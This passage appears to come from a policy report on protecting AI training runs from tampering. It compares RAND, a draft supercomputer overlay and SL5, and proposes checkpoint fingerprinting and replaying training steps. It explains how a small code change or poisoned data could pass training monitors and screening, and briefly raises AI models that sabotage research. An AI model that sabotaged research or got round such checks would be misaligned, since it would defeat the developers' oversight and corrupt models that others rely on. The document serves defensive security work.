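None of these documents gives a developer a reliable way to verify that nobody has altered a training run. RAND explicitly left the integrity and availability of models out of its 2024 report. The draft supercomputer overlay limits its main integrity control to system software and excludes user-managed files, which would normally include training code and checkpoints.

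SL5 goes further because it is meant to protect integrity as well as secrecy. It requires signed code in the enclaves, and staff would have to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But an insider might get a harmful change approved and signed. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening cannot reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. Their first version has no measures specifically for AI models that try to sabotage research, though they expect later versions to address this.

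Tampering is harder to contain than theft because it may require very little data. A bandwidth limit can slow a thief who has to move hundreds of gigabytes out of the cluster, but a saboteur may need to change only a few lines of code or one setting. An intruder who took over a training controller like ByteDance's could spread that change through the whole job, and a monitor like the K2 Team's would not detect it if the model's prediction errors still looked normal.

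Accidental errors make detection even harder. Guo and Tomlinson warn that faulty chips can silently produce wrong results, so an investigator who finds a suspicious calculation cannot assume that someone caused it. They recommend tracking where data came from and keeping version histories, which would help reconstruct what happened. Those records are useful only if an intruder in the management zone cannot rewrite them.

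A future standard could require developers to record a fingerprint of the code, data and settings behind each checkpoint, and to store it where the cluster's administrators cannot change it. A separate team could then repeat a sample of the training steps on other machines and compare the results. Repeating the steps would be expensive, and small numerical differences between machines could cause false alarms. The comparison would also miss malicious data that was already in the training set when it was approved.

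Responsibility is unclear when a developer rents its cluster. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI companies, and the draft overlay suggests that systems with several tenants may need a separate overlay. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" between users, model owners and data centre operators, but do not specify what each must prove to the others. A developer could follow every rule for its own staff and still depend on a provider whose administrators can change the servers used for a training run.
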